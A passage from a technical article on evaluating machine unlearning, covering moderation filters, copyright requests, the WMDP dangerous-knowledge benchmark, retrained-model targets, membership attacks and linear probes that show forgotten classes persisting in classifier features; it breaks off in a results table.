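Many image search systems rely on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers, so that a search can return the existing images closest to a query. A recogniser used this way can do harm directly, by selecting explicit images to show. Earlier work retrained CLIP so that unsafe queries ended up near safe images, but this can considerably reduce the model's accuracy. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) attributes part of this loss to forcing every unsafe concept towards one fixed safe target. By sending each concept to its nearest safe alternative, its method recovered up to 8.0% in accuracy over earlier approaches when classifying images into categories that the model had not specifically trained on.

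Moderation filters recognise explicit images so that platforms can block them, and the first premise leads to the wrong conclusion about such filters. Suppose a platform checks a million uploads, 10,000 of them explicit, using a filter with two labels, "explicit" and "acceptable". If the filter catches 95% of the explicit images, 500 get through. If the filter then forgets the explicit class, only one label remains, so it marks every upload as acceptable and all 10,000 explicit images get through. This result is perfect by the class-level test, because forget accuracy is zero, accuracy on acceptable images is 100%, and both match the retrained reference.

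A filter with more categories might fail less badly. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset that covers twenty kinds of unsafe content, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. If a classifier with one label for each kind forgot only "nudity", it would probably classify many nude images as "sexual", much as the networks retrained without trucks classified most trucks as automobiles. The platform could still block those images, but only because forgetting the class had made little practical difference.

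Poppi and colleagues raise this problem for CLIP. They write that unlearning unsafe concepts reduces unwanted results but also limits a model's ability to tell safe content from unsafe. They instead preserve the distinction by training the model to place safe content near the centre of a curved space and unsafe content further out, so that distance from the centre indicates how unsafe something is. Because the model can still recognise explicit images, it can flag them, or move an unsafe query towards the centre and return something safe but related.

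The experiments in *SalUn* also depend on such a recogniser. They use NudeNet's count of exposed body parts to judge whether the generator has changed. If someone applied class-level forgetting to NudeNet itself, the count would drop to zero for every generator, including the original Stable Diffusion.

Some requests concern explicit images in a filter's training data. A person might find their own intimate photographs there, or the images might be illegal to possess. The images and their influence should then be removed, but the filter should still detect others like them. Because only scattered examples are removed, a filter retrained without them would probably still flag them, and zero forget accuracy would mean that the removal had gone wrong.

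Bogen and colleagues give a real example of the same tension. Facebook once tried to stop the spread of intimate images posted without consent. It asked users to upload the images, because it needed copies to identify and remove them elsewhere on its platform.

### Copyrighted characters

A request to remove a copyrighted character most likely comes from the rights holder, such as a film studio. The complaint against an image generator is that when someone asks for the character, the model draws a picture too close to the original. Bogen and colleagues explain that US copyright law protects original expression, such as a particular drawing, but not the ideas or facts in it. Courts therefore ask whether a suspected copy is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression.

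A classifier that labels a picture "Mickey Mouse" outputs only a name. The name shares no line, colour or pose with a protected drawing, so a court could not compare it with the drawing. A copyright complaint about the classifier would have to concern the copies used in training, which are the images that developers collected into a dataset and fed to the model in batches.

Those copies may or may not be lawful. Bogen and colleagues write about generative models, but developers also copy images to train classifiers. The researchers note that building a dataset and training on it can both involve copying, and that not all such copying infringes copyright. In the cases they consider most closely comparable, US courts have accepted intermediate copies, made to generate new outputs, as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The outcome depends on the facts of each case,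 including the effect on the market for the original, and other countries have different rules.

Making the classifier forget the character would do little about any of this. The images stay in the dataset until someone deletes them, and changing the model's weights does not undo past copying. A rights holder might also object to whatever the weights retain from the images. Bogen and colleagues leave aside the legal status of a model's weights. Forget accuracy would be weak evidence of what the weights retain, because it measures only which labels the model gives.

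Deleting the images and retraining would respond to a complaint about training copies much more directly. If the images made up the whole class, the new classifier would also lose the ability to name the character, but this would be a side effect, because the rights holder had objected to the use of the pictures. The protected images may also not make up a class. Images of one studio's characters could be spread across "toy", "costume" and "poster", alongside many images that belong to other people.

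The rights holder might even want a classifier to keep the class. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter must recognise Spider-Man to block pictures of him, and that it probably learned to recognise him from such pictures. A company that wants to keep the character out of its generator's output may therefore need a classifier that still recognises him.

### How language-model tests measure dangerous knowledge

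Researchers usually test a language model for dangerous knowledge by asking it questions. The best-known set of questions is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right.

Academics and consultants based WMDP on threat models, which describe how a language model might help at each stage of an attack. For a biological attack, the stages run from planning, through designing and building an agent, to testing it. For a cyberattack, they run from gathering information about a target to what happens after the break-in. They then wrote questions that someone preparing such an attack might face, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

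WMDP sorts knowledge by how hazardous it is. The lowest level covers general facts, such as that ransomware is a type of malware, and the highest includes instructions for making smallpox. WMDP tests the level in between, which includes laboratory techniques for reconstructing viruses, because publishing questions about the most dangerous material could help an attacker. The hope is that a model without the intermediate knowledge will lack the most dangerous knowledge too.

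Papers from 2026 still use the WMDP benchmark. *ICCU* (2026), which tests a way of making language models refuse questions on chosen topics, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, a total of 3,668, whereas the WMDP paper gives 4,157. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set consists of papers and documents about the hazardous subjects, and the data to keep is ordinary encyclopaedia text. A successful method should bring accuracy on WMDP down towards 25%, the level of guessing, without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Gradient ascent came close to 25% on WMDP but also substantially lowered the MMLU score, much as it damaged performance on the other classes in the *SalUn* classifier.

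A class label has no comparable connection to harm. The WMDP questions come from an account of what an attacker would need to learn, whereas the label "revolver" comes from a list of visible objects. The label also does not separate harmless from hazardous knowledge within the class. A classifier either names the revolver or does not, with no intermediate level of knowledge such as how the parts fit together. In WMDP, the test differs from the material being removed, since the unlearning method works on documents and the questions check whether the model can still use related facts. In a class-level test, the forgotten images and the test images are usually the same kind of photograph.

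Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They do not say that a high-scoring model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions do not account for the possibility that a user supplies the missing information in the prompt and asks the model to reason about it.

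More recent papers have tried to measure other weaknesses in the benchmark. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the documents supplied for forgetting contain the knowledge that the questions test. It searched the documents for longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore forget the documents completely and still answer many questions from other sources, so a score above 25% does not prove that the method failed.

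Some of the questions are not about anything dangerous. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of 128 cybersecurity questions to be harmless. One of them asks which command changes a file's permissions. The original model answered 58% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. If a method removed all the dangerous knowledge and left the rest alone, the model should guess on 108 questions and keep its usual accuracy on the other 20, for an expected score of

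(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

On this estimate, a model that scores 25% has probably lost some harmless knowledge as well.

Class-level forgetting does better on some of these points because it has a complete forget set and a retrained reference. WMDP has no retrained reference because researchers apply unlearning to large models that others have trained, often without knowing what was in the training data. Adding a weapons class to CIFAR-10 would keep all the advantages of the class-level test, but the score would still not measure whether a model could help anyone make a weapon.

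## Matching a retrained model versus losing the knowledge

The second premise is that a model retrained without the forgotten data is the right target. That depends on why someone wants the data removed. They may want a classifier that behaves as if it had never trained on their data, which retraining always achieves. Or they may want a classifier that can no longer do a particular thing, such as tell automobiles from other vehicles. Retraining achieves this only if the classifier cannot learn the ability from the remaining data.

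Triantafillou and colleagues explain that the usual definition of unlearning covers only the extra knowledge a model gained from training on the forget set. What the model would have learned without that set is supposed to stay. Researchers have built definitions, attacks and removal methods both for matching a retrained model and for removing the knowledge altogether, and the same model can do well on one aim and badly on the other.

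### The same weights or the same outputs

Baumhauer and colleagues give a strong and a weak definition of unlearning a class. Both definitions compare the unlearned classifier with one retrained without the class, and neither classifier has an output for that class.

The strong definition applies the condition for exact unlearning to a whole class. It requires the weights of the unlearned classifier to have the same distribution as those of the retrained one.

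The weak definition concerns only the scores. Write h_u for the unlearned classifier, h_r for the retrained one and X for a random image. Weak unlearning requires that

h_u(X) has the same distribution as h_r(X).

Any method that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, but the reverse is not true. Baumhauer and colleagues introduced the weak definition because the strong one may be unattainable, given how hard it is to tell how a network represents what it has learned.

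Baumhauer and colleagues also point out how someone could abuse the weak definition. A company that has to forget a class could train a new classifier without that class, store it next to the old one, and answer every query with the new one. The outputs would be exactly right, but the company would still have the old classifier. They therefore say that the weak definition is suitable only for people who act in good faith.

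A looser definition, that the model "could have been obtained" without the deleted data, has a worse problem, which is that every model satisfies it. Computers store weights with finite precision, so someone could in principle guess any model's weights without looking at any data. The definition therefore has to account for how likely each model is.

### Linear filtration

Baumhauer and colleagues designed linear filtration to meet the weak definition approximately. It changes only the classifier head. They describe it for a head without added constants, where the scores are h(x) = Wφ(x).

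1. For each of the k classes, run some images of that class through the model and average their scores. Each average is a list of k numbers. Put these lists side by side as the columns of a square matrix A.
2. Write down the averages that the new model should have. For every class it keeps, this is the old average with the airplane score deleted. For airplane images, choose a new list v of k − 1 scores. These columns form a matrix B.
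3. Compute F = BA⁻¹, the linear map that turns each old average into the desired one.
4. Replace the head's weights W with FW, and delete W.

The result depends on v. If v is the old average for airplane images with the airplane score deleted, the method amounts to deleting the class's output. The remaining scores for an airplane image are unusually low, because the original model was trained to give airplanes a high score for "airplane" and low scores for everything else. Normalization, the version Baumhauer and colleagues recommend, therefore adds the same constant c to every number in v, so that their mean equals the mean of the other columns of B. Suppose only two classes remain, the average airplane image scores 1 and −3 on them, and the other columns average 4. The mean of 1 and −3 is −1, so c is 5 and v becomes (6, 2).

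To test the method, they trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 without the airplanes. They applied filtration to the first hundred and recorded the scores that all 200 networks gave to the test images. A second classifier then had to tell from the scores of a single image whether the network behind them had ever trained on airplanes. It learned from 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the other 30. Baumhauer and colleagues report its advantage over guessing,

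advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5),

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect attack. These are the results for images of the forgotten classes, when the second classifier was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the label of the most similar examples it has already seen:

| Dataset | Forgotten | Advantage after deleting the output | Advantage after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
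| CIFAR-10 | Airplanes | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| MNIST | The digit 0 | 0.593 | 0.327 |
| AT&T Faces | 4 of 40 people | 0.467 | 0.381 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 57%. Ten images per class were enough to bring the advantage below 0.2. Filling v with random numbers or zeros did not help, so the gain came from choosing plausible scores. The improvement was smallest for faces, although Baumhauer and colleagues had in mind a request from one person.

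The algebra shows how little normalization changes. For any image x, the new score for each remaining class i is

new scoreᵢ(x) = old scoreᵢ(x) + c · t(x),

where t(x) is the airplane entry of A⁻¹h(x). It equals 1 for the average airplane scores and 0 for the average scores of any other class. The added amount differs between images but is the same for every class, so it cancels out when the model converts scores into probabilities. A normalized model therefore gives exactly the same labels and probabilities as a model with the airplane output deleted. Baumhauer and colleagues did find that normalization changed none of the labels on the test set.

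Their attack used the raw scores, so the fall from 0.609 to 0.146 applies only to an attacker who can see them. For anyone who sees only probabilities, the two models are identical. Normalization also left the features φ(x) unchanged. It made the model look much more like a retrained one by the weak definition without removing anything the network had learned about airplanes.

### Detecting a forgotten class from its neighbours

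A network retrained without automobiles labels most of them as trucks, so matching its outputs takes more than never predicting "automobile". Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 test images. The original network had a separate cluster for automobiles, but in the retrained network that cluster had merged with the trucks.

The Class Membership Inference Attack uses this pattern. It is described as a game in which an attacker receives the name of a class and a model chosen by coin toss from two candidates. One candidate was retrained without the class, and the other was trained on it and then put through unlearning. The attacker has to work out which of the two it received.

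For automobiles, the attacker first trains a few reference models without them (three in the main experiments). For each of the nine remaining classes, the attacker trains a small classifier to tell that class from the other eight, using only the score that a reference model gives each test image for that class. The attacker then runs the test images of automobiles through each small classifier and measures what percentage it accepts. The truck classifier accepts the most, so the attacker repeats the truck test on the suspect model and compares the two percentages.

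In a harder version, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, trained the original model on one half, and let the attacker use only the other half to train a single reference model. The table shows how many automobiles passed as trucks in each version. TREW is their own unlearning method.

| Model | Standard attack | Attacker without the training data |
|---|---|---|
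| Retrained without automobiles | 90.1% | 83.1% |
| TREW | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7% | 66.8% |
| The method of Kodge and colleagues | 52.2% | 47.9% |
| Random relabelling | 35.2% | 26.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1% | 12.8% |
| SalUn | 6.5% | 2.1% |

A percentage far from the retrained model's in either direction distinguishes the model from a retrained one. SalUn did worst, probably because it trains the model on the forgotten images with random labels, so the model learns no preference for "truck" over "frog". This problem barely shows in the usual measures. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed each of the ten classes in turn, SalUn had an average forget accuracy of zero and a membership score of 96.3, close to the retrained model's 100. On the new attack, it averaged 9.6, compared with 95.3 for the retrained model.

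The attack is a useful check on any claim that a model matches a retrained one. It detects whether the class was ever in the training data, and how much that matters depends on the class. Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a model once trained on automobiles, but if the class is a patient in a clinic's database, the attacker learns that the person was a patient there.

### Training a model to make the same mistakes

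The goal of this work is close to the weak definition. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines unlearning for classifiers by the observed behaviour of retrained models. Tilted REWeighting (TREW) is designed to predict that behaviour and train the model to copy it.

TREW starts with the rescaling that Zhou and colleagues used for their training targets. With f for the forgotten class, the rescaled probabilities are

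p̃(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(f | x)) for every other class y.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained models favour similar classes more strongly than this proportional split does, so TREW tilts the probabilities towards them:

q(y | x) = p̃(y | x) · exp(β s_y) / Σⱼ p̃(j | x) · exp(β sⱼ).

Here s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. With β = 0 the formula gives the plain rescaling. To find s_y, the method takes the cosine similarity between the two classes' rows in the classifier head, multiplies it by 5, and converts the results for all the remaining classes into shares that add up to one. The experiments use β = 10.

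Suppose the original model looks at a picture and gives automobile a probability of 0.90, truck 0.06 and ship 0.02, with the remaining 0.02 divided equally among airplane and the six animal classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report cosine similarities to the automobile class of 0.937 for trucks, 0.922 for ships and 0.919 for airplanes. For each animal class, this example uses an assumed value of 0.865, which reproduces the average tilt they report for trucks.

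| | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After rescaling | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Similarity s | – | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.130 for airplanes, 0.099 for each animal |
| Multiplier exp(10s) | – | 4.15 | 3.74 | 3.67 for airplanes, 2.70 for each animal |
| TREW target | 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

For trucks, 0.60 × 4.15 = 2.49. The products for all nine classes add up to 3.81, so the target for trucks is 2.49 / 3.81 ≈ 0.65. The tilt has moved five percentage points from the airplanes and animals to trucks. The method then trains the model on these targets for the forgotten images and on the ordinary labels for the retained ones.

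Such small shifts had a large effect on the attack. In a separate set of runs, the retrained model classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks, compared with 47.2% after plain rescaling and 82.1% after TREW with β = 10. With β = 20, the figure rose to 98.6%, above the retrained model's, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from about 94% to 78%.

TREW succeeds against this attack partly because it trains the model to do what the attack measures. It did less well against U-LiRA, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tested. U-LiRA uses several unlearned and several retrained models to infer which kind produced a given prediction. If unlearning has worked, it should be right half the time. It was right 71.1% of the time for TREW, 72.6% for plain fine-tuning and 97.5% for SalUn. On this test, TREW is much closer to retraining than SalUn is but only slightly closer than fine-tuning,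 and an attacker can still often tell it from a retrained model.

### When the target depends on the order of training

All of these methods treat the retrained model as a fixed target. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods using only the forget set may be unable to match the retrained model reliably when the original model was trained in stages, each on different data.

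They prove it for linear regression with more weights than training examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on B and then on A. They have seen the same data but end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the forget set then pushes them further apart. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

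Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forgotten examples and the step size. Along the directions in which the forgotten examples lie, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than one. If that number were 1.1, the difference would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The predictions of the two models eventually differ so much that they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. Someone who doesn't know the order of training cannot tell which one, if either, is close.

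Yu and colleagues saw the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one dataset, the forget set. The resulting change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Models that trained on the forget set last were usually the slowest to forget it.

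This has a limited effect on class-level forgetting, because most CIFAR-10 classifiers train in a single stage on shuffled images, and the theorem does not cover methods that also use the retain set, such as TREW. But many larger classifiers train first on ImageNet and then on a smaller dataset. For those, a method such as gradient ascent may come close to retraining on one model but not on another trained on the same data in a different order.

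### Failing despite a perfect match

In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues object to the retrained model as a target for a different reason. They consider a user who says "remove my knowledge" and then tests the model. If the model can still do the same thing with what it learned from other data, the user will see no difference and will not believe anything was removed. Their alternative goal, Knowledge Deletion, requires that nobody can use the forgotten knowledge, through either the model's answers or its features, and that the rest of the model's knowledge remains usable. They keep the retrained model as the standard only for membership inference.

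The Knowledge Retention score uses a linear probe to measure what remains of a class in the features. Even a model that never trained on that class can fail by this measure.

Their method, Erasing Space Concept or ESC, removes part of the feature space. It passes the forgotten images through φ and collects the features in a matrix Z, with one column per image. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, factors this matrix as Z = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions in the feature space, ordered by how much they contribute to the features of the forgotten images. ESC drops the first few columns, which leaves a smaller matrix U_P, and replaces the features of every image with

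U_P U_Pᵀ φ(x).

Dropping the directions removes everything that lies along them, for the kept classes as well as the forgotten one. ESC needs no training and no retained images. A second version, ESC-T, trains a mask that blocks individual entries of U instead of whole columns.

Lee and colleagues removed one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on training images, first with the model's own head and then with the probe:

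| Model | Forgotten class, own head | Forgotten class, probe | Kept classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 41.3% | 96.2% |
| ESC | 9.5% | 8.5% | 97.5% |
| ESC-T | 0% | 29.5% | 97.3% |

The two goals conflict here. The retrained network had never seen the forgotten class, yet a new head using its features recognised 41.3% of the images, about four times the rate of guessing among ten classes. That is too much retained knowledge by the standard of Knowledge Deletion. ESC reduced the figure to 8.5%, slightly below guessing, but this is about 33 percentage points away from matching the retrained network.

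No method can satisfy both standards in this case. To get below 41.3%, a method has to remove information that the network would have learned from other classes anyway. The resulting model may be unnaturally bad at one kind of image, which could reveal what somebody asked to have removed. An attacker who ran the same probe on a retrained model would notice the gap, much as attackers can notice the unnatural confidence that Golatkar and colleagues described as a Streisand effect.

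Removing more knowledge than retraining does can also lower accuracy on the kept classes. When Lee and colleagues used ESC to remove ten classes from CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten training images fell to 0.3%, compared with 54.7% for the retrained reference. Accuracy on test images of the kept classes was 74.2%, compared with 78.9% for the reference. The 54.7% may overstate what retraining leaves behind, because this reference started from a network trained on ImageNet, which could already have learned useful features. This concern applies less to the CIFAR-10 result.

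Another problem with counting ESC as deletion is that it applies its projection after φ and leaves φ unchanged. Someone with a copy of the model's weights could skip the projection and use the original features to recognise the forgotten class as well as before. ESC therefore makes the knowledge unavailable only to people who receive just the projected features or the final answers. The company that stores its old classifier next to a new one achieves something similar, and Baumhauer and colleagues rightly say that it has deleted nothing.

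### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two things that people often call unlearning. Removal takes particular examples out of the training data so that they have no influence on the model. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the model contains. Deleting a class's output and filtering answers before a user sees them are both suppression. ESC is also closer to suppression, because it keeps the feature extractor that learned from the forgotten images.

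Bogen and colleagues argue that removing training data and suppressing outputs cannot substitute for each other. A model with suppressed outputs may still hold the information, which a clever prompt or a later change to the system may bring out. Suppression is therefore unlikely to be enough if a law requires the removal of training data. Removing data has limits too, since a model can produce something that resembles data it never trained on. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining guarantees only that the deleted examples had no influence on the new model, not that the model lacks any particular capability.

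Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse drawings, so it can serve as the retrained reference for a request to remove them. But the data do include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World, and the model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked. Someone who compared an unlearned generator with CommonCanvas would have to count the ability to draw Mickey Mouse as correct.

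It can also be unclear which model is the reference. To retrain a generator without Spider-Man, someone has to decide whether photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes count. Removing too little data leaves the character in the model. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but would also remove much that nobody wanted to lose. Class-level forgetting avoids this difficulty because the label determines the forget set, so its reference looks clearer than it would be for most real requests.

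The probe results of Lee and colleagues show that classifiers also have a gap, though a smaller one, between what a model trained on and what it can do. Retraining left out the class's name and all its images, but a new head could still use the resulting features to identify the class.

### Which goal fits which request

For privacy, the right goal depends on the complaint. If a company used someone's photographs without consent, the wrong was using them, and retraining without them corrects it. Bogen and colleagues note that it may not matter then if the model can still infer things about the person, as long as the inferences rest on data the company was allowed to use. Matching a retrained model is the right goal in this case, and the attack by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues is a sensible test of it.

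If the person objects to what the model can infer, the retrained model is a poor standard for forgetting. A model never trained on Anna's medical records may still predict her illness from her age, her address and the records of similar patients. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Courts have also accepted suppression for some privacy complaints. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of searches for a person's name in EU countries, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information.

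In face recognition, copying a retrained model can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose a door camera has one class per employee, and Anna leaves the company. A model retrained without her photographs has no label for her, so it will probably identify her as the colleague she most resembles. TREW would train the old model to make the same mistake. That hides Anna's past employment, but it might also open the door for her under a colleague's name. A system that labels her "unknown" would be better for both Anna and the company.

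Each goal addresses part of a copyright complaint. Retraining addresses an objection to training on a studio's drawings, but it doesn't ensure that a generator will stop producing similar pictures, as CommonCanvas shows. Making the model lose all knowledge of the studio's character would remove too much. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model might also have to lose other cartoon mice, and that parody and criticism can be lawful uses of the character.

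A retrained model is weak evidence in court of whether an artist's work caused a generator to produce similar images. An AI company could retrain its generator without the work, show that the new model still produces similar images, and argue that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies of the work or pictures based on it may remain in the training data. An artist could argue the opposite if the images changed after retraining, but two models trained on exactly the same data can also produce different images.

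The aim of removing dangerous knowledge is to remove the model's ability to help someone do harm. If the fear is that a model will help make a poison, it does not matter whether it learned the method from a particular paper or worked it out from ordinary chemistry. A retrained model that can still explain the method has failed, and so has an unlearned model that matches it perfectly. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly point out that a membership attack may find no trace of the forgotten documents while the model retains knowledge of the subject from others, so passing this test is weak evidence of safety.

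For such cases, they suggest a more demanding reference, a model retrained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, including examples not listed in the request. This works well if the behaviour comes from an identifiable part of the data, but they acknowledge that some abilities do not. The ability to detect edges in images, for instance, may come from almost any picture, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out. Much of chemistry is probably similar, in which case no retrained model can serve as the target.

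*Knowledge Deletion*, as Lee and colleagues define it, comes closer to what a dangerous-knowledge request needs because it concerns what someone can still do with the model. Their linear probe tests whether the model can still be used to recognise a class of images, but a language model would need a test of the dangerous task itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for language models, proposes reserving the term for deleting a specified set of training data, with retraining as the standard. Under that proposal, a developer who wants a model to lose a dangerous ability would have to call the goal something else and state a different guarantee, because closeness to a retrained model would no longer count as proof.

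## What low accuracy on the forgotten class leaves inside the network

The third premise is that low forget accuracy shows the method has removed the knowledge. A classifier's answers depend on both its features and its head, and changing either can bring forget accuracy to zero. If only the head has changed, the network still computes everything it learned about the class, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fit a new head to use that knowledge.

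### How the head alone can hide a class

Unlike deleting a class's output, methods such as SalUn and Negative Gradient Plus can change the features too, but Gao and colleagues found that several of them get most of their effect from the head. They explain this with neural collapse, a regular pattern that forms when training continues after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly.

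In a fully collapsed network, all images of a class have almost the same features, so one point, the class mean, can stand for the whole class. The class means lie as far apart as possible, at equal angles around a common centre. The head's row for each class points in the same direction as the class mean, and the network gives every image the label of the nearest mean. Let μₖ be the mean of class k, measured from the centre and scaled to length one. With K classes, any two different means satisfy

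μᵢ · μⱼ = −1 / (K − 1),

which is −1/9 for CIFAR-10.

Gao and colleagues work out what happens if someone unlearns class k by gradient ascent, with training on the retain set alongside, while the features stay fixed. The best head is then

wₖ = −(1 − γ) μₖ, and wᵢ ∝ α μᵢ + β μₖ for every other class i,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row turns to point away from its own images, and the other rows lean slightly towards them. For illustration, take automobiles as the forgotten class, with α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2:

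| Image | Automobile score | Truck score | Score of each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, before | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Automobile, after | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truck, before | −0.11 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Truck, after | 0.09 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

The network now mislabels every automobile and still recognises every truck, although no feature has changed. Real networks collapse only approximately, and real unlearning moves the features somewhat, but Gao and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After unlearning, the head rows of the kept classes still matched their class means, while the row of the forgotten class had moved far from its own mean. They call this feature-classifier misalignment.

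They also froze the features and trained only the head with each method. On CIFAR-10, Negative Gradient Plus, random relabelling, SalUn and SCRUB all still reached a forget accuracy of zero, with slightly higher retain accuracy than when the full network was trained. Fine-tuning only the head also reduced forget accuracy to zero, compared with 47.7% when fine-tuning the full network.

In the reverse experiment, Gao and colleagues tied each row of the head to the current mean of its class's features, so that the head could no longer drift away from them. With this change, accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0% to 80.7% for random relabelling and from 0% to 78.1% for SalUn, so neither method had removed much information about the class from the features.

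The usual output measures can't detect what remains inside the network. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) showed this in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* with a deliberately superficial method. They froze all the layers before the head and trained the head to copy the original model's probabilities, with the forgotten class set to zero and the rest rescaled. On CIFAR-10 this took 6.2 seconds, compared with three to six and a half minutes for five published methods. The resulting model was closer to the retrained reference than any of the five on membership inference, and second closest on a comparison of output probabilities.

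Sometimes the hiding is visible in the constant that the head adds to a class's score. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* reports that several existing methods, when used to make a small network forget cats, made this constant strongly negative for the cat class. That lowers the cat score for every image, whatever its features contain.

### What a linear probe recovers

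To see what remained in the features, Gao and colleagues trained a linear probe on images of all classes, including the forgotten ones, and tested it on new images. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for TinyImageNet. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. The four unlearned models scored between 0% and 5.5% on the same classes with their own classification heads.

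| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | TinyImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Random relabelling | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Negative Gradient Plus | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |

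After SalUn, the probe recognised the forgotten CIFAR-10 class nearly as well as the original model had. This is weak evidence that SalUn removed almost nothing, because a probe on the retrained reference (last row) still reached 77.4%. With one class of CIFAR-100 removed, it reached 85.2%, which is better than the original model. The retrained networks never saw the removed class, so these scores can't reflect leftover knowledge. They come from features learned from other classes and from the labelled images that the tester supplied.

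The raw score is the right measure for Knowledge Deletion, the goal of Lee and colleagues. Only the amount by which it exceeds the retrained reference model's score shows whether a method removed what the model gained from training on the class.

For SalUn, that excess is 15 points on CIFAR-10, −7 for one CIFAR-100 class, 12 for ten CIFAR-100 classes and 26 for twenty TinyImageNet classes. For Negative Gradient Plus, it ranges from −18 to 24 points. The ten CIFAR-100 classes made up two whole superclasses, so removing them left the reference with far fewer similar classes from which to learn suitable features. That probably explains why the reference's score dropped and the excess became visible. When only one class is removed and similar classes remain, a probe is a poor way to distinguish leftover knowledge of that class from features learned from the others.

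The reference value also has to come from the same experiment. Lee and colleagues measured a much lower 41.3% after retraining, but they used a different setup and measured it on training images.

### How much information the layers hold

A probe trained on less data depends more on what the features already contain. Jeon and colleagues trained a fresh head on each model using only 2% of CIFAR-10, about 1,000 images. The retrained reference reached at most 41% on the forgotten class, while SalUn, random relabelling and Bad Teacher (which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten images) all exceeded 82%. This gap of more than 40 points is much harder to explain by borrowed features than the 15-point gap from the full probe.

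They then looked at layers before the last one. Let Z be the features at some layer, and let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise. The mutual information I(Z; Y) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. To estimate it, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, reset the layers after it, and train those to distinguish forgotten images from the rest. Their Information Difference Index adds up the results over the later layers and compares three models:

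IDI = Σ [I(Z_unlearned; Y) − I(Z_retrained; Y)] / Σ [I(Z_original; Y) − I(Z_retrained; Y)].

A value of 1 means the unlearned model holds as much of this information as the original, and 0 means it holds no more than the retrained reference. The formula accounts for the objection about borrowed features by first subtracting whatever the reference can separate.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | IDI, one CIFAR-10 class | IDI, five ImageNet classes |
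|---|---|---|---|
| Training only the head | 95.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 95.4% | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Random relabelling | 95.7% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.1% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
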